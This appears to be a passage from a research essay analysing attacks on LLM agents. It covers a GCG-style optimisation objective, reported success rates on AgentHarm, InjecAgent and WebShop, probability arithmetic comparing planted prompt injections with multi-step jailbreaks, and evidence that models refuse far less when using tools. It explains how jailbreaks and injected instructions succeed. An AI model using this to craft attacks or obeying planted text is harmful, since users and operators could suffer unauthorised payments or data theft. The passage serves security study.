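$$\nabla_s \log \mathbb{E}[\psi(Y)] = \sum_y \frac{p(y \mid x,s)\,\psi(y)}{\mathbb{E}[\psi(Y)]}\,\nabla_s \log p(y \mid x,s).$$

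The fractions add up to 1, so raising the expected harmfulness is like running GCG on many targets at once, each weighted by how harmful it is and how likely the model already is to produce it. These weights change as the string changes, so the attacker has to keep recalculating them.

For a chatbot jailbreak, many answers may be harmful, so the weight can spread over all of them. For a planted instruction to make a particular payment, $\psi$ is 1 if the output contains the right tool call and 0 otherwise, so the expected harmfulness is the attack success rate. At the start of a search, nearly every sample scores 0 and gives the search no direction. AutoInject had the same problem and dealt with it by ranking its failed attempts.

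Xu and colleagues' method runs the agent several times and builds its targets from those runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in 75% of AgentHarm cases, where the user attacks, and 49% of InjecAgent cases, where an outsider plants the text. It succeeded in 27% of cases in WebShop, a simulated online shop where planted text has to make the agent choose a particular wrong product. With its usual target, an agreeing reply, GCG succeeded in 37.5%, 30% and 0% of these cases, respectively.

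The ordering fits the idea that an outsider faces a harder task, but the comparison is uneven because the search ran for up to 1,000 steps on AgentHarm and up to 500 on the other two, and the tasks differ in difficulty. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it outperformed the next-best method on InjecAgent by only two points.

### Two sums

Suppose a planted text succeeds 1% of the time when an agent reads it. If agents read it 100 times and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one success is

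$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Now suppose a user has jailbroken an agent and wants it to carry out a ten-step task. If the jailbreak has a 90% chance of holding at each step, again independently, the probability that it lasts to the end is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

The attacker's chance of success rises with each reading of the planted text, which has to work only once, but falls with each step of the jailbreak, because the agent can refuse at any step and the jailbreak has to work at all of them. At the same per-step success rate, a chatbot jailbreak that needs only one answer would succeed 90% of the time.

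Real attacks often require several steps, which lowers the chance of success, and allow repeated attempts, which raises it. A planted instruction that needs several actions, such as fetching data and then sending it, can fail at any of them. A user whose jailbreak fails partway can start again, and three independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of completing every step, give about a 73% chance of at least one complete run.

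Both results depend heavily on independence. Without it, the same 1% success rate per reading could give anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of at least one success in 100 readings, and the same 90% rate per step could give anything from a 0% to a 90% chance that a jailbreak lasts to the end. Suppose the planted text always works on one agent in 100 and never on the rest. If one randomly chosen agent reads it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is still 1%. If all 100 agents read it once each, one of them is certain to obey it. Similarly, a jailbreak that always holds after passing the first step lasts to the end 90% of the time.

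The evidence points to several kinds of dependence between attempts. Published rates for Claude Opus 4.6 show that some scenarios are much more resistant than others. But the prompts that Wicaksono and colleagues reused often failed where they had just succeeded, so chance plays a part even when the text and context stay the same. A successful attack can also prevent further attempts, because an operator who notices one stolen payment will probably remove the email that caused it.

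In a jailbreak, a model that agrees at one step may be more likely to agree at the next, which is the assumption behind GCG's agreeing opening. But a long task can also reveal its purpose, as one eventually did in the Talos logs to a model helping with a supposed home-network test. Nobody seems to have measured how the chance of refusal changes from step to step on a current agent, so the second sum is only an illustration.

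### Larger consequences or a different problem

Several results support the view that attacks on agents are just jailbreaks and prompt injections with larger consequences. Chatbot jailbreaks worked unchanged on Kumar and colleagues' browser agents, and Xu and colleagues' formula covers both chatbots and agents. The models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested still registered harmful requests as harmful when they had tools.

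Agent attacks and single-turn jailbreaks seem to differ in more than their consequences, because a model can refuse the same requests far less often when told to use tools than in chat. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of AgentHarm's requests in chat and 9.6% when told to use tools. The change of measure may account for some of that gap, but chat results still don't predict which models will do well as agents. Seven of the eight models refused between 89% and 99.8% of requests in chat, and between 9.6% and 79.4% when told to use tools.

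The objection is weaker still for text that an outsider plants. Whether this attack works can depend on where the agent finds the text, which isn't a factor when a user types a request into a chatbot. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually ignored false advice in a document but nearly always followed the same text in a server's reply. Forged tool calls differ most from a jailbreak, because the software can run them without the model producing anything.

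Not all of the differences make agents easier to attack. Three of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested made unsafe tool calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. The objection is strongest when users jailbreak their own agents, because the main barrier is still trained refusal, though in a weaker form. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much weaker refusal is in current products.
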